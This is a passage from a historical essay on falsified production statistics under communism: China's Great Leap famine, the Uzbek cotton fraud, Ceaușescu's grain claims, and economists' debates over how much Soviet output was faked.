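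Even if nobody lies, a fixed quota can produce this pattern of worse famine in regions that grow more food. For example, two regions with equal populations might each need 70 tons of grain. The fertile one expects to harvest 150 tons and owes 75, and the poorer one expects 100 and owes 25, so each expects to keep 75. If both harvests fall by 20 percent and the quotas stay the same, the fertile region keeps 45 tons and the poorer one keeps 55.

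Fan and colleagues object that procurement was more flexible in other years. After the 1954 floods, for example, the state reduced procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent 0.45 million tons into the province. Across the country, provinces whose output fell gave up less grain in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. The two explanations are fairly compatible. Quotas based on earlier harvests help explain why fertile regions suffered so much, and false reports help explain why nobody lowered the quotas in time.

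Officials' ambitions may explain why some provinces took more grain than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had less status and more to gain from promotion. Under alternate members, excess procurement was about 3 percent higher and the excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher.

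Many later studies cite this result, but it may be wrong. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership. The difference in procurement at the cut-off was three times the average difference between the two groups. This supports the original idea, but less convincingly than an independent study would, because it comes from one of the same researchers.

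He and Wu emphasise fear instead. They collected data on about 1,400 counties and found that where the party had purged more people as "rightists" in 1957 and 1958, officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Counties with harsher purges might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties that the party's armies had occupied slightly earlier or later in the civil war. Those occupied later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. They found no sign that the purge had replaced county party leaders with more radical ones, which suggests that it changed how existing leaders behaved.

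The economists Li and Yang (2005), in *The great leap forward*, attribute 61 percent of the collapse in grain output to two policies: moving resources from farming to industry and taking too much grain from peasants. An earlier version, written with An, attributed more than 80 percent to the same two causes, with excess procurement alone responsible for 51.7 percent. Bad weather accounted for 16.2 percent and communal dining halls, which served free meals and wasted food, for 17.5 percent. The shares depend on the model, but both versions attribute far more of the collapse to policy than to weather. The Communist Party's official account called the period "three years of natural calamities".

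False reports contributed to both policies by making the leadership think that farms could spare the grain and the workers. They were not the only reason, since the leadership had decided to industrialise rapidly before it saw the first record harvest. Fan Ziying also warns that statistical studies may exaggerate the importance of procurement.

### How much Mao knew

Some historians think Mao had enough information to stop the famine and chose to carry on. In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou Xun (2016) argues from state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it.

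There is good evidence that the centre received early warnings. Li Ruojian (2008), in *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗*, quotes an internal report from the state news agency dated 10 January 1959. It listed 534,000 cases of swelling caused by hunger in Yunnan between February and October 1958, with 45,000 deaths, and 152,000 cases with 7,465 deaths in four prefectures of Henan in the last four months of that year. Li thinks these figures understated the problem. But middle-ranking and senior officials read such reports, so they can't have been completely unaware of it.

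Provincial officials also sent a few reports of grain shortages in 1959. The centre told them to find their own solutions. A few months later the officials replied that they had the problem under control, although the famine was getting worse. As in Riazan, the centre relied on the people responsible for a problem to report whether they had solved it.

In early 1959 Mao spoke about taking too much from the peasants and compared China's policies with those of Stalin, who he thought had "drained the pond to catch the fish". He meant mainly the resources the new communes were taking for themselves, but Bernstein notes that in August 1962 Mao also admitted that the state had procured too much. He said the leadership had insisted in 1959 and 1960 that there was enough grain when there was not.

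Dikötter blames Mao more directly. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, he describes a report of 30 November 1960 about officials torturing villagers. They mutilated and branded one man for digging up a potato. The report went to the top leadership, most likely including Mao. It is evidence of officials' brutality, but the centre had already learned of the famine by then, so it is weak evidence of what Mao knew in 1959.

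According to the historian Frank Dikötter, Mao told officials at a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 to procure up to a third of the grain, and said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians reply that Mao was using a figure of speech to argue for cutting the number of industrial projects. The instruction to take a third is also ambiguous, because a third of the reported harvest would have been about half of the real one.

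Bernstein seems to have become more critical of the Chinese leadership. In 1984 he contrasted Stalin, who deliberately squeezed the peasants, with Chinese leaders who had misjudged the harvest because of false reports. He called his 2006 article on Mao and the famine "A Study in Wilfulness".

Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would knowingly have accepted millions of deaths. The peasants were the party's main supporters, famines had helped bring down several Chinese dynasties, and Mao reversed most of his policies once he recognised the scale of the disaster. These are good reasons to think he did not want a famine, but much weaker reasons to think he would have acted on an early warning if that meant admitting his campaign had failed.

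China's leaders were probably partly ignorant of the famine and partly indifferent to it. By early 1959 they knew that people in several provinces were dying of hunger, but they probably did not know how many, and they still believed the harvest was large. They could have found out more by sending investigators whom local officials did not control. Instead, in the summer of 1959, Mao punished a colleague who had raised the problem of false reports.

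### Lushan and Xinyang

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the excesses of the Great Leap and the widespread false reporting of high yields, but did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as an attack on his leadership. The party condemned Peng in August, and he lost his post.

Fan and colleagues' draft dates the meeting to November 1959. The difference matters because most of the year's harvest was already in by November. Peng fell in August, so local officials heard about it just before they had to report the autumn crop and collect the grain, and they had strong reason to report another success.

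That same August, the government reduced its figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tons to 250 million, which was still 25 percent too high. The leadership thereby acknowledged that officials had lied, but it was also making it more dangerous to report the next harvest accurately.

The consequences were especially terrible in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local officials took far too much grain and persecuted peasants who resisted. When people began to starve, the officials covered it up and stopped refugees from leaving, which also kept them from spreading the news.

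Mao learned about Xinyang only on 24 October 1960, according to Fan and colleagues, six months after the worst of the deaths. Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's former party leader, defended himself shortly before he died in 1993. The South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not only place* quotes him objecting to the term "Xinyang incident" because mass starvation had occurred in many places in the spring of 1960. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but death rates from other provinces support his claim.

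### The corrections of 1961 and 1962

After the news from Xinyang, Mao sent other leaders to investigate different parts of the country and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. The bodyguards had no harvest quotas to meet and did not depend on local officials for their careers, so they could give him an independent check that the statistical system no longer provided.

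Liu Shaoqi, head of state and second most powerful man in the party, spent several weeks in his home province of Hunan in the first half of 1961. Bernstein quotes his remark there about officials who had reported yields of up to 5,000 jin per mu: "The Central Committee knew only how to procure more grain." As a result, Liu said, people had starved and families had broken up. Fan and colleagues think Liu and then the other leaders understood the scale of the false reporting only after this visit.

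The central government had already begun to change its policies by then, and over the next two years it reversed most of the decisions that the false harvest figures had encouraged. China went from net exports of 2.7 million tons of grain in 1960 to net imports of 4.5 million in 1961, a swing of about 7 million tons. Procurement fell by more than a fifth in 1961 and again in 1962. The government sent millions of workers back to their villages, and farmers planted more grain.

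Excess deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, although peasants had less grain after procurement in 1961 than in either of the two previous years. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that relief worked and could have saved many people earlier. They are probably right, but many of the weakest people had already died by 1961, which would have lowered the death rate even without relief.

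Statisticians also recalculated the harvests and arrived at 200 million tons for 1958. Some provincial offices may still have had the real figures that Xue Muqiao had advised them to keep. In April 1962 the party and government ordered a return to a centralised statistical system, in which local statisticians again answered to the national bureau.

Mao faced unusually strong criticism at a party conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, and Liu took over much of the running of the country. Four years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu from power. The death rates for the famine years stayed secret until the early 1980s.

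## Cotton in Uzbekistan and grain in Romania, 1965–1989

After Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, regional officials became much safer in their jobs. Brezhnev called his policy "trust in cadres" (party officials). In *Too Much Trust*, Gorlizki (2010) argues that Khrushchev's experiments with new institutions had failed, so Brezhnev relied on long personal relationships to get things done with less bargaining and supervision.

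Kirov, where Pcheliakov had dismissed dozens of district leaders in the 1950s, is one of the three regions in the study. A later party leader there, Petukhov, issued only one formal reprimand in eight years and complained that he could influence people only by talking to them. Brezhnev was similarly gentle. His son-in-law Yuri Churbanov, a police official who was later imprisoned for taking bribes from Uzbekistan, wrote admiringly that Brezhnev could take people to task without ever offending them.

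Complaints from below also achieved less. In March 1969 a man named Uianaev wrote to Brezhnev about favouritism in Kabardino-Balkaria, in the North Caucasus. The Central Committee asked for more evidence and he sent 14 pages, but the region's leader stayed in office until 1985.

In the earlier example of the pump factory, the director's expected penalty was 150 roubles. If the chance of exposure stays at 5 percent but exposure brings only a private rebuke, which the director minds as much as losing perhaps 300 roubles, the expected penalty falls to 15. A false report that earns a 300-rouble bonus is then profitable unless exposure is certain. Long terms in office also gave officials time to build the loyalty that had protected Larionov in Riazan. Gorlizki did not measure false reporting, so its growth under Brezhnev is an inference from these weaker deterrents, but the Uzbek case fits it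 well.

### Six million tons

Sharof Rashidov led the Communist Party of Uzbekistan from 1959 until his death in 1983. Under him the republic more than doubled its cotton production and came to supply over 60 percent of the Soviet total. The Soviet Union needed cotton for gunpowder and missile propellant as well as cloth. In *Hoover Digest* (2018), the historian Riccardo Mario Cucciolla describes a bargain in which Moscow gave local leaders public resources and considerable freedom in return for loyalty and cotton.

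For the second half of the 1970s, Soviet planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan. The republic had a little over two million hectares under intensive cotton cultivation, so it would have needed nearly three tons from every hectare. Farms had already given up crop rotation and used large amounts of pesticide, and irrigation was draining the Aral Sea. Rashidov accepted the target, although Cucciolla (2017), in *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia*, thinks it was physically impossible. Cucciolla explains that reaching it by any means became a question of political survival for the Uzbek leadership.

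Islam Karimov, who became Uzbekistan's leader in 1989, later claimed that Moscow had removed officials who objected and promoted those who promised to fulfil a five-year plan in two years. He joked that by then the only places left to sow cotton were windowsills and roofs. Karimov had political reasons to blame Moscow, but his description resembles what happened in Riazan, where officials also competed to promise more than they could produce.

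### From the farm to the mill

Raw cotton is fibre still attached to the seed. Farms took it to a collection point, where staff weighed it, tested its quality and issued a receipt. A ginning plant then separated the fibre from the seeds and sent it to textile mills, many of them in Russia. A farm could report cotton it had never picked only if somebody at the collection point signed for it, and the gin and the mill then had to account for the missing weight.

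Raw cotton loses a lot of weight in processing, which made false output reports easier to hide. In a 1981 article in an Uzbek social science journal, Sadykov listed what a ton of raw cotton normally yielded: 340 kilograms of fibre, 250 of seed cake, 170 of husks, 110 of oil and 8 of lint. These add up to 878 kilograms. Most of the other 122 was presumably moisture, dirt and waste, and the amount would have varied with the weather and how carefully the cotton was picked.

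Suppose a farm delivers 90 tons of cotton and the collection point signs for 100. The gin should then produce 34 tons of fibre, but it can make only 30.6. Its managers can explain part of the gap by recording that the cotton was unusually damp or dirty. For the rest, they can send the mill 30.6 tons with papers for a larger amount, or pass off waste as fibre. Either way, the mill's director has to sign for fibre that has not arrived, and then explain why the mill has made less cloth than its records of fibre received would imply.

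The mill was therefore best placed to check the whole chain independently, and it had good reason to complain. In the Uzbek fraud, officials bribed people at the points where the missing cotton would have been noticed. In early 1984 the KGB arrested directors of cotton plants in Russia as well as in Uzbekistan, which suggests that the collusion reached the final buyers.

Similar tricks at collection points continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Eleven years after independence, IWPR, an organisation that trains and publishes local journalists, reported that a downpour had washed away 8,000 hectares of cotton in Jizzakh region, but the government had not lowered the region's target. A laboratory assistant at one collection point said that farmers had paid officials there more than 10 million sums, about $8,000, for false entries. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan*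 (2018) describes a cruder method. A collection point employee said that bags of sand had been turning up among the cotton for more than a week, apparently on the orders of the district head. When staff reported it, their managers told them to work quietly and not interfere.

### Where the bribes came from

Under Khrushchev, buy-backs and carousels had cost the farms money. In Uzbekistan the state paid for the falsely reported cotton and nobody had to return the money, so those involved could use it to conceal the fraud.

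The fullest official account is a decree that the Uzbek party and government issued in June 1986, which *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) quotes at length. According to the decree, farms reported 4.548 million tons of non-existent cotton between 1978 and 1983 and received 2.866 billion roubles for it, or about 630 roubles a ton. They paid out 1.178 billion of this, about 41 percent, supposedly as wages. Soviet enterprises paid one another by bank transfer and drew cash mainly to pay their workers, so inventing wages was a convenient way to withdraw the money as cash. Much of the money went on bribes, according to the decree.

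At these prices, a farm that invented 1,000 tons of cotton received 630,000 roubles, while the average Soviet wage was about 170 roubles a month. The money could pay for the silence of staff at the collection point, the gin and the mill, and leave plenty for the police and party officials. The Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told* reported that investigators believed corruption had become the main occupation of hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. The party leader of Khorezm region told investigators that he had paid Rashidov 1.5 million roubles for the title of Hero of Socialist Labour.

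Harrison mentions Soviet managers who faked their plan results so that nobody would look into their other crimes, such as embezzlement. In Uzbekistan, the false reports themselves brought in the money that was stolen. Officials who would once have been content to report 100 percent of the plan and keep their jobs now earned more for every extra ton they invented.

### How much cotton was missing

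The highest estimate of the missing cotton is about 3.6 times the lowest.

| Source | Period | Missing cotton per year (tons) | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decree of June 1986 | 1978–83 | 758,000 | 2.866 billion roubles in total |
| Investigators | 1983 only | 981,000 | 757 million roubles |
| Cucciolla in the Hoover Institution magazine | annual | about 500,000 | "billions of rubles" a year |
| Andrea Graziosi, cited by Cucciolla | annual | 270,000–340,000 | – |
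| William Clark and Leslie Holmes, cited by Cucciolla | 1976–83 | – | almost 4 billion roubles in total |

Some of these figures may refer to raw cotton and others to fibre, which would explain most of the disagreement. By Sadykov's ratio, 758,000 tons of raw cotton would have produced about 258,000 tons of fibre, and 981,000 tons would have produced about 334,000, which is very close to Graziosi's range. This is only a guess, because none of the sources gives this explanation.

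The estimates of the money lost agree more closely. The decree's total averages 478 million roubles a year, and the eight-year total of about 4 billion roubles averages about 500 million. In January 1988 *Pravda* put the loss at no less than $6.5 billion, also about 4 billion roubles at the official exchange rate, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in Facts and Details' *Cotton in Uzbekistan*. A loss of billions every year is much too high, since half a million tons would have cost the state only about 315 million roubles at the decree's average price.

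If Uzbekistan was reporting about six million tons a year, the decree implies that about one in eight of those tons did not exist. By Sadykov's figures, the missing cotton would have made about 2.7 billion metres of cloth a year.

### The investigation

The central government did not learn of the fraud by checking the cotton. Investigators had pursued senior Uzbek officials in the mid-1970s and jailed the head of the republic's supreme court. But their case against Yadgar Nasriddinova, one of the republic's best-known politicians, failed because she had influence with Brezhnev. After Brezhnev died in November 1982, his successor, Yuri Andropov, began a campaign against corruption. Andropov had run the KGB for 15 years and probably already knew a good deal about Uzbekistan.

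In April 1983 the KGB caught the head of the economic crime police in Bukhara, in the southwest of the republic, taking a bribe. Prosecutors from Moscow, led by Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, took over the case. According to *Up Against the “Mafia”*, a Soviet article on the website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, Rashidov had the leaders of the republic's KGB removed, which left Gdlian's team isolated. Many officials wanted to treat Bukhara as a local matter. Rashidov died suddenly on 31 October 1983. According to some accounts he killed himself, but the cause of death remains disputed.

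Cucciolla traces the exposure of the fraud to Andropov's campaign and the Bukhara arrests. A popular story, which Facts and Details repeats without giving a source, instead credits spy satellites that photographed empty fields that were supposed to be full of cotton. Without better evidence, this story is probably a legend. Satellite images could have revealed unplanted fields, and officials did exaggerate the planted area, but the images would have been much less useful for catching a collection point that signed for 100 tons from a field that had produced 90.

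The purge grew quickly after Rashidov's death. In June 1984 Yegor Ligachev, a senior party official from Moscow, chaired a meeting of the Uzbek party leadership that extended the campaign to every branch of the economy. In October 1984 a foreign newspaper article, *The great Uzbek scandal rocks Russia*, reported that the purge was drawing to an end, but it lasted five more years. By January 1985 ten of the republic's 13 regional party leaders had lost their posts, along with 260 city and district secretaries. Moscow sent hundreds of mostly Russian officials to replace Uzbeks in important posts.

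Cucciolla estimates that the affair involved 58,000 officials, more than 20,000 of whom faced criminal charges. A little over 4,000 seem to have been convicted. Not all of them had falsified cotton figures, since investigators found corruption throughout the economy. Many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

In August 1986 a court sentenced Vakhbozhan Usmanov, the former cotton minister, to death. Soviet media reported that Abduvakhid Karimov, the former party leader of Bukhara, was also sentenced to death, though other accounts give his sentence as 20 years in prison. Churbanov, who had become the country's second most senior police official, went on trial in 1988, accused of taking 650,000 roubles in bribes. The court rejected many of the charges, convicted him of taking about 90,000, and sentenced him to 12 years.

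### Torture claims and acquittals

Gdlian and Ivanov became celebrities, and in 1989 they began accusing members of the national leadership, including Ligachev, of taking Uzbek bribes. That September the Soviet Union's deputy prosecutor general told an Uzbek newspaper that the two men had extorted confessions, sometimes through torture. Another prosecutor, Viktor Iliukhin, accused them of "gross illegal methods of investigation".

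The party leadership had obvious reasons to discredit two men accusing it of corruption. But the accusations against the two men are serious enough that confessions from the affair, such as the one about Rashidov's 1.5 million roubles, are weak evidence by themselves.

Uzbek courts re-examined more than 800 sentences in 1990. In February 1991 the republic's supreme court overturned another 241 cases and cleared 1,600 people, who received more than 1.5 million roubles in compensation. In December 1991, just before the presidential election, Karimov pardoned those still in prison. The acquittals were about as political as the original trials. Cucciolla argues that Karimov used the affair to present himself as the defender of a nation Moscow had humiliated, and that this helped him win over the old elite.

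Rashidov's reputation also changed completely. The 1986 decree had blamed him personally for the fraud, and the authorities had removed his name from public places. The Moscow Times' *Rashidov Rehabilitated* reported that the Uzbek government celebrated "the end of our persecution" in November 1992, on what would have been his 75th birthday. His home town now has a museum about him.

Even Karimov did not deny that officials had falsified the figures. He told the newspaper *Izvestiia* in 1991 that some of the convictions were justified, and he blamed the fraud on Moscow's demands for cotton. The investigators and their critics disagreed about who was guilty and how prosecutors had treated the accused, but both accepted that much of the reported cotton had never existed.

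### Romania's 60 million tons

In November 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led Romania since 1965, told a party congress that the country had harvested 60 million tons of grain that year. He was overthrown and shot a month later. The figure published after the revolution was about 18 million tons, less than a third of what he had announced.

Later harvests support the lower figure. The Moscow Times reported that Romania produced 15.5 million tons in 1993 and that its agriculture ministry expected a "record" 19 million in 1994. The country had about 15 million hectares of farmland, including pastures, orchards and vineyards, so a harvest of 60 million tons would have required an average of four tons of grain per hectare across all of it.

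Ceaușescu proclaimed a "new agrarian revolution" and demanded yields far beyond what Romanian farms had ever achieved. County party leaders depended on him for their posts, and those who reported record yields could win the title of Hero of the New Agrarian Revolution. They gave him the figures he wanted, much as Chinese provincial leaders did for Mao in 1958. How individual farms and counties arrived at their totals is much less clear than in the Chinese or Uzbek cases.

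The size of the exaggeration probably depended on what officials were reporting. Uzbek officials reported deliveries, and each false ton needed a receipt, a payment and a buyer willing to keep quiet. Even with plenty of money for bribes, they added only about 14 percent to the real crop. Romanian officials reported harvests, which needed no buyer, so they could add 42 million tons without persuading anyone to sign for them. There is no sign that the state paid for this grain.

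Ordinary Romanians could see that the reported figure of 60 million tons of grain was false. It would have come to about 2.6 tons for every person in the country, yet food was rationed throughout the 1980s while Ceaușescu cut imports and exported food to repay Romania's foreign debt. He announced in March 1989 that the debt had been paid off.

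## How much Soviet output was faked: estimates and explanations from 1956 to the opened archives

After the revolution, Romania replaced Ceaușescu's 60 million tons with a corrected figure. No government did this for the whole Soviet economy, so economists have had to estimate indirectly how much output managers invented. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove suggested that, for one important purpose, economists did not need to know the amount.

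### The law of equal cheating

Nove accepted that false reports made Soviet output look larger than it was. But he saw no reason why managers across the economy would "falsify more in one year than in another", so the growth rate should still be about right. Economists came to call this the law of equal cheating. The table shows how it works when real output grows by 6 percent.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
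|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 100 | 106 | 6.0% |
| Reported, with 5% added in both years | 105 | 111.3 | 6.0% |
| Reported, with 5% added and then 8% | 105 | 114.5 | 9.0% |
| Reported, with 8% added and then 5% | 108 | 111.3 | 3.1% |

The law holds only if the false share of reported output stays the same, not the false amount. If managers added 5 units every year while true output rose from 100 to 106, reported output would rise from 105 to 111, and growth would look slightly too low.

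Even when cheating increases, it has a limited effect on average reported growth over a long period. If real output grows by 5 percent a year for 30 years while the false addition rises from nothing to 20 percent of real output, reported growth averages 5.6 percent a year. If the same increase happened in a single year, reported growth that year would be 26 percent.

Nutter and colleagues doubted that Soviet exaggeration had grown steadily over time, except in comparisons with 1913 or 1928. They found no sign of widespread distortion in Tsarist statistics, so measuring growth from 1913 meant comparing fairly reliable figures with inflated ones.

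Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that Nove's law occupied an "unmerited throne". Harrison explains that economists relied on it because it was convenient and they had no alternative. Grossman and later Stephen Shenfield, another specialist in Soviet statistics, suspected that managers lied more when their plans were harder to meet.

Suppose the plan rises from 100 to 106 while real output rises from 98 to 100. If managers report what the plan requires, reported growth is 6 percent when real growth is about 2 percent. The figures follow the plan instead of production, and they are least accurate in bad years, when the leadership most needs accurate ones.

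Cheating can also increase as people learn how to do it. Harrison cites Martha Lampland's research on Hungary in the 1950s, where officials used made-up figures to teach barely numerate farmers how to keep accounts. Some farmers then learned to adjust such figures to suit themselves.

The law stopped holding once incentives changed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the Jamestown Foundation, firms were mainly tempted to underreport output to avoid tax. Some still exaggerated it to get bank loans or subsidies, so nobody could be sure whether reported output was too high or too low.

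### What former insiders told interviewers

Cheating could be large even if its level stayed constant. Until the archives opened, the best evidence of how large it was came from people who had left the Soviet Union.

Joseph Berliner's interviewees in the 1950s said that managers often "prolonged the day", counting goods finished after the deadline. Managers rarely took a figure "out of the air", which people regarded as a great crime. In 1986 Shenfield and Philip Hanson published interviews with former statistical staff and concluded that *pripiski* were widespread but usually small. Two years later Susan Linz reported much the same from former managers and other employees. Nearly all her interviewees knew about false reports, except the accountants, who may have been reluctant to discuss documents they had prepared.

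Harrison points out that these studies collected impressions rather than measurements. The Soviet authorities allowed only fairly junior staff to emigrate, and many of them knew about frauds only at second hand. A junior accountant in a Moscow factory would have had little chance of learning about the fraud in Uzbekistan, where about one in eight reported tons of cotton did not exist.

Still, the studies' findings are very similar and suggest that ordinary fraud had little effect on national totals. If every factory had inflated its output by 1 or 2 percent, total Soviet output would have been overstated by the same percentage.

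### Khanin, Selyunin and hidden price rises

In early 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin published "The Cunning Figure" in the literary magazine *Novyi mir*. The article caused a sensation by arguing that official statistics had enormously exaggerated Soviet growth. Khanin (2016) defended the work in *Надо ли защищать советскую экономику лукавыми цифрами?*, where he compared his results with those of the Soviet statistical office and the CIA.

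| Period | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–60 | ×2.65 | ×1.73 | ×2.00 |
| 1961–65 | ×1.37 | ×1.28 | ×1.24 |
| 1966–70 | ×1.45 | ×1.29 | ×1.22 |
| 1971–75 | ×1.32 | ×1.20 | ×1.17 |
| 1976–80 | ×1.23 | ×1.09 | ×1.05 |
| 1981–85 | ×1.19 | ×1.14 | ×1.03 |
| Whole period | ×10.18 | ×4.26 | ×3.83 |
| Average per year | 6.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The CIA measured gross national product, which includes services, while the other two columns show the narrower Soviet measure of national income. Removing services from the CIA's figures makes little difference to the comparison. Without services, the CIA's figures show output growing by a factor of 4.45 over 1951–80, compared with 8.55 in the official figures and 3.71 in Khanin's.

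False reports cannot explain the whole gap between the official figures and Khanin's. If every report in 1950 was honest and the gap came entirely from invented output, 62 percent of the output the Soviet Union reported in 1985 would have had to be fictional.

Khanin mainly blamed hidden price rises, which explain the gap much more easily than invented output does. Statisticians would only have had to miss inflation of about 2.8 percent a year. Price rises accumulate, because a factory that wins approval for an inflated price can use it again the next year and raise it further. But a manager who invents thirty pumps has to invent another thirty the following year just to keep the total the same.

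Factories could raise prices in this way because planners needed a price for every new product. Until 1950 planners measured output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", but Harrison found that only a minority of these prices came from real sales in that year. Officials and producers invented the rest later, including prices for goods that had not existed in 1926. At these prices, Soviet industrial production supposedly grew more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950.

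A comparison with the United States shows how implausible such figures could be. Nutter and colleagues estimated that Soviet industry produced 14 percent as much as American industry in 1913. By 1955, according to official indexes, Soviet production had multiplied by 27 and American production by 4.7. That growth would have brought Soviet industry to about 80 percent of the American level, but Soviet officials claimed only 36 percent, and Nutter and colleagues calculated 23 percent.

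Economists can avoid hidden inflation by counting goods instead of adding up their prices. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* describes indexes that combine the physical output of a sample of goods using fixed prices. This also limits double counting, such as counting steel once as steel and again as part of a tractor. On these indexes, growth was much slower than the official rate, and the countries seldom met their overall plans.

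Khanin also relied mainly on physical quantities. He used six methods for industry and three each for construction and the national product, so he could check them against one another. He thought the CIA still used too many official figures given in roubles. Its estimates showed machinery output growing by 90 percent in the 1970s, while output of steel and other ferrous metals grew by only 28 percent and nonferrous metals by 51 percent. Machines can become lighter or more sophisticated, but the difference is suspiciously large.

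Counts in tons still include *pripiski* because they come from the same factory reports. A mill that makes 70 tons of steel and claims 100 adds 30 false tons to a physical index too. Khanin and the CIA removed much of the hidden inflation from their estimates of Soviet growth, but they still depended on an assumption like Nove's law to deal with false reports.

In 1991 a panel that included Berliner and Linz reviewed the CIA's work for the US House of Representatives. It called Khanin's method naive and said nobody could reproduce his results. Khanin replied that Nove had reconstructed his estimates in 1984 from just two articles, but conceded that his own book, with nearly all the calculations, came out only in 1991. Two Russian specialists, Kudrov and Ponomarenko, later criticised his methods but considered his results much more reliable than the official figures. Eidelman, a longtime employee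 of the Soviet statistical office, used its internal records to produce even lower estimates.

Another critic, Soltan Dzarasov, objected that a country growing as slowly as Khanin claimed could not have out-produced Nazi-controlled Europe in modern weapons. Khanin answered that the government had moved a large share of output from household consumption into investment and arms, and that the Allies had sent supplies during the war. This is a good reply, since a country can build many tanks without a large economy if its people consume very little.

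Khanin was defending his own work, but the CIA's figures also show less than half the official growth. Khanin and the CIA disagree more about the 1980s. The CIA estimated that the economy grew by 2.7 percent a year between 1981 and 1985, while Khanin estimated 0.6 percent.

### Three waves of fraud

The archives allowed historians to study false reports separately from price rises. In the party control commission's files, Harrison found three waves of cases between 1943 and 1962. The first was during the war, the second peaked in 1952, and the third and largest peaked in 1960. After each peak, cases fell to zero or nearly zero.

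The methods of falsification also changed. Borrowed output dominated the wartime cases, hidden reserves and simple fraud appeared between 1947 and 1952, and joint schemes between farms and buyers dominated from 1957 to 1961.

A wave of cases can mean that managers are cheating more or that investigators are looking harder. Harrison argues that a crackdown would bring in many minor offences, so the average loss per case should fall as the number of cases rises. He found the opposite. His estimate, based on 59 observations, is

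ln(loss in roubles) = 11.3 + 0.116 × number of cases that year

This implies a typical loss of about 90,000 roubles in a year with one case and about 260,000 in a year with ten. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had given too little attention to warnings it received about false reports in agriculture, so greater vigilance probably does not explain the 1960 peak.

These arguments are fairly good but not conclusive. The commission chose which complaints to investigate, and in a year with many complaints it could have picked the largest frauds. The enormous farm schemes around 1960 may also account for much of the relationship. In a 2009 draft, Harrison himself wrote that the data could not clearly separate changes in offending from changes in detection.

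If the waves were real, Nove's law was wrong, at least for large frauds. Harrison still thinks false reports probably did not distort estimates of long-run growth much. Managers who borrowed output had to make it up later, and officials were supposed to remove the frauds they discovered from the figures. Published meat production did fall slightly in 1960 and 1961, which suggests that statisticians corrected at least some of the false deliveries. But growth figures for particular years, especially around 1959, may be badly wrong.

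### The frauds that nobody reported

The party files contain about five cases a year from a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. If small frauds were as common as the interviewees claimed, almost all of them are missing from the files. Harrison knew the size of the fraud relative to the plan in 39 court and party cases, and it was below 4 percent in only five.

Harrison estimated how many minor frauds came to light using this formula:

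reporting rate = r × p(1 − π) / [π(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of minor frauds among the reported cases, *π* is their share among all frauds, and *r* is the proportion of major frauds that somebody reported. Harrison set *p* at 1/20, *π* at 17/18 and *r* at 1/3:

1/3 × (1/20 × 1/18) / (17/18 × 19/20) = 1/969

To illustrate with whole numbers, suppose there were 57 major frauds and a third of them, 19, reached the files. If one reported case in twenty is minor, the files also contain one minor fraud. If minor frauds were 17 times as common as major ones, there were 969 of them, and 968 never reached the files.

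The number 17 comes from research on scientists, not Soviet managers. Daniele Fanelli combined surveys in which about 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating data and up to 34 percent admitted to lesser misconduct, such as dropping inconvenient results. These surveys counted people who admitted to misconduct, but Harrison needed the number of frauds, and one manager could commit many by adding a few pumps to the output report every month for years.

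The other two values are also uncertain. Harrison set *p* by treating the smallest 5 percent of party cases as minor, which puts the dividing line at about 1.6 percent of the plan. He offered no evidence that a third of major frauds came to light. The estimate changes considerably with different assumptions:

| Assumption | Minor frauds reported |
|---|---|
| Harrison's values | 1 in 969 |
| Every major fraud reported | 1 in 323 |
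| One major fraud in ten reported | 1 in 3,230 |
| Five minor frauds for each major one | 1 in 285 |
| One reported case in ten is minor | 1 in 459 |

Under all of these assumptions, the files contain only a tiny fraction of minor frauds, which is probably right. But "one in a thousand" is only an illustration. It also applies only to cases that reached these files, since local party committees dealt with many others themselves. It does not show how much output was false, because a thousand small frauds could add up to less than one large one.

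### Were medium-sized rings better at hiding?

Harrison also used the number of people accused together to look for hidden fraud. A director acting alone has no buyer or accountant to back up the false report. In a large group, somebody is likely to talk. If each member has an independent 3 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks is 11 percent in a group of four, 31 percent in a group of 12 and 90 percent in a group of 76.

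In 1960 investigators in Mordovia, southeast of Moscow, found a ring of 76 people who knew about a scheme involving thousands of tons of dairy products and almost a million eggs. The ring included 39 farm managers, 24 local officials and 13 buying agents.

Harrison concludes that rings of three to five people were the best at avoiding detection, because few of them appear among the detected frauds. He reports that of the 59 trials in 1946 and 1947, 37 had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six to 12.

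These numbers add up to 48, not 59. The total of 163 defendants and the average and spread that Harrison reports fit much better if the other 11 trials also had three to five defendants. That would make 17 medium-sized trials, too many to call a shortage. In the party investigations, 34 cases involved three to five people, almost as many as the 39 with one or two.

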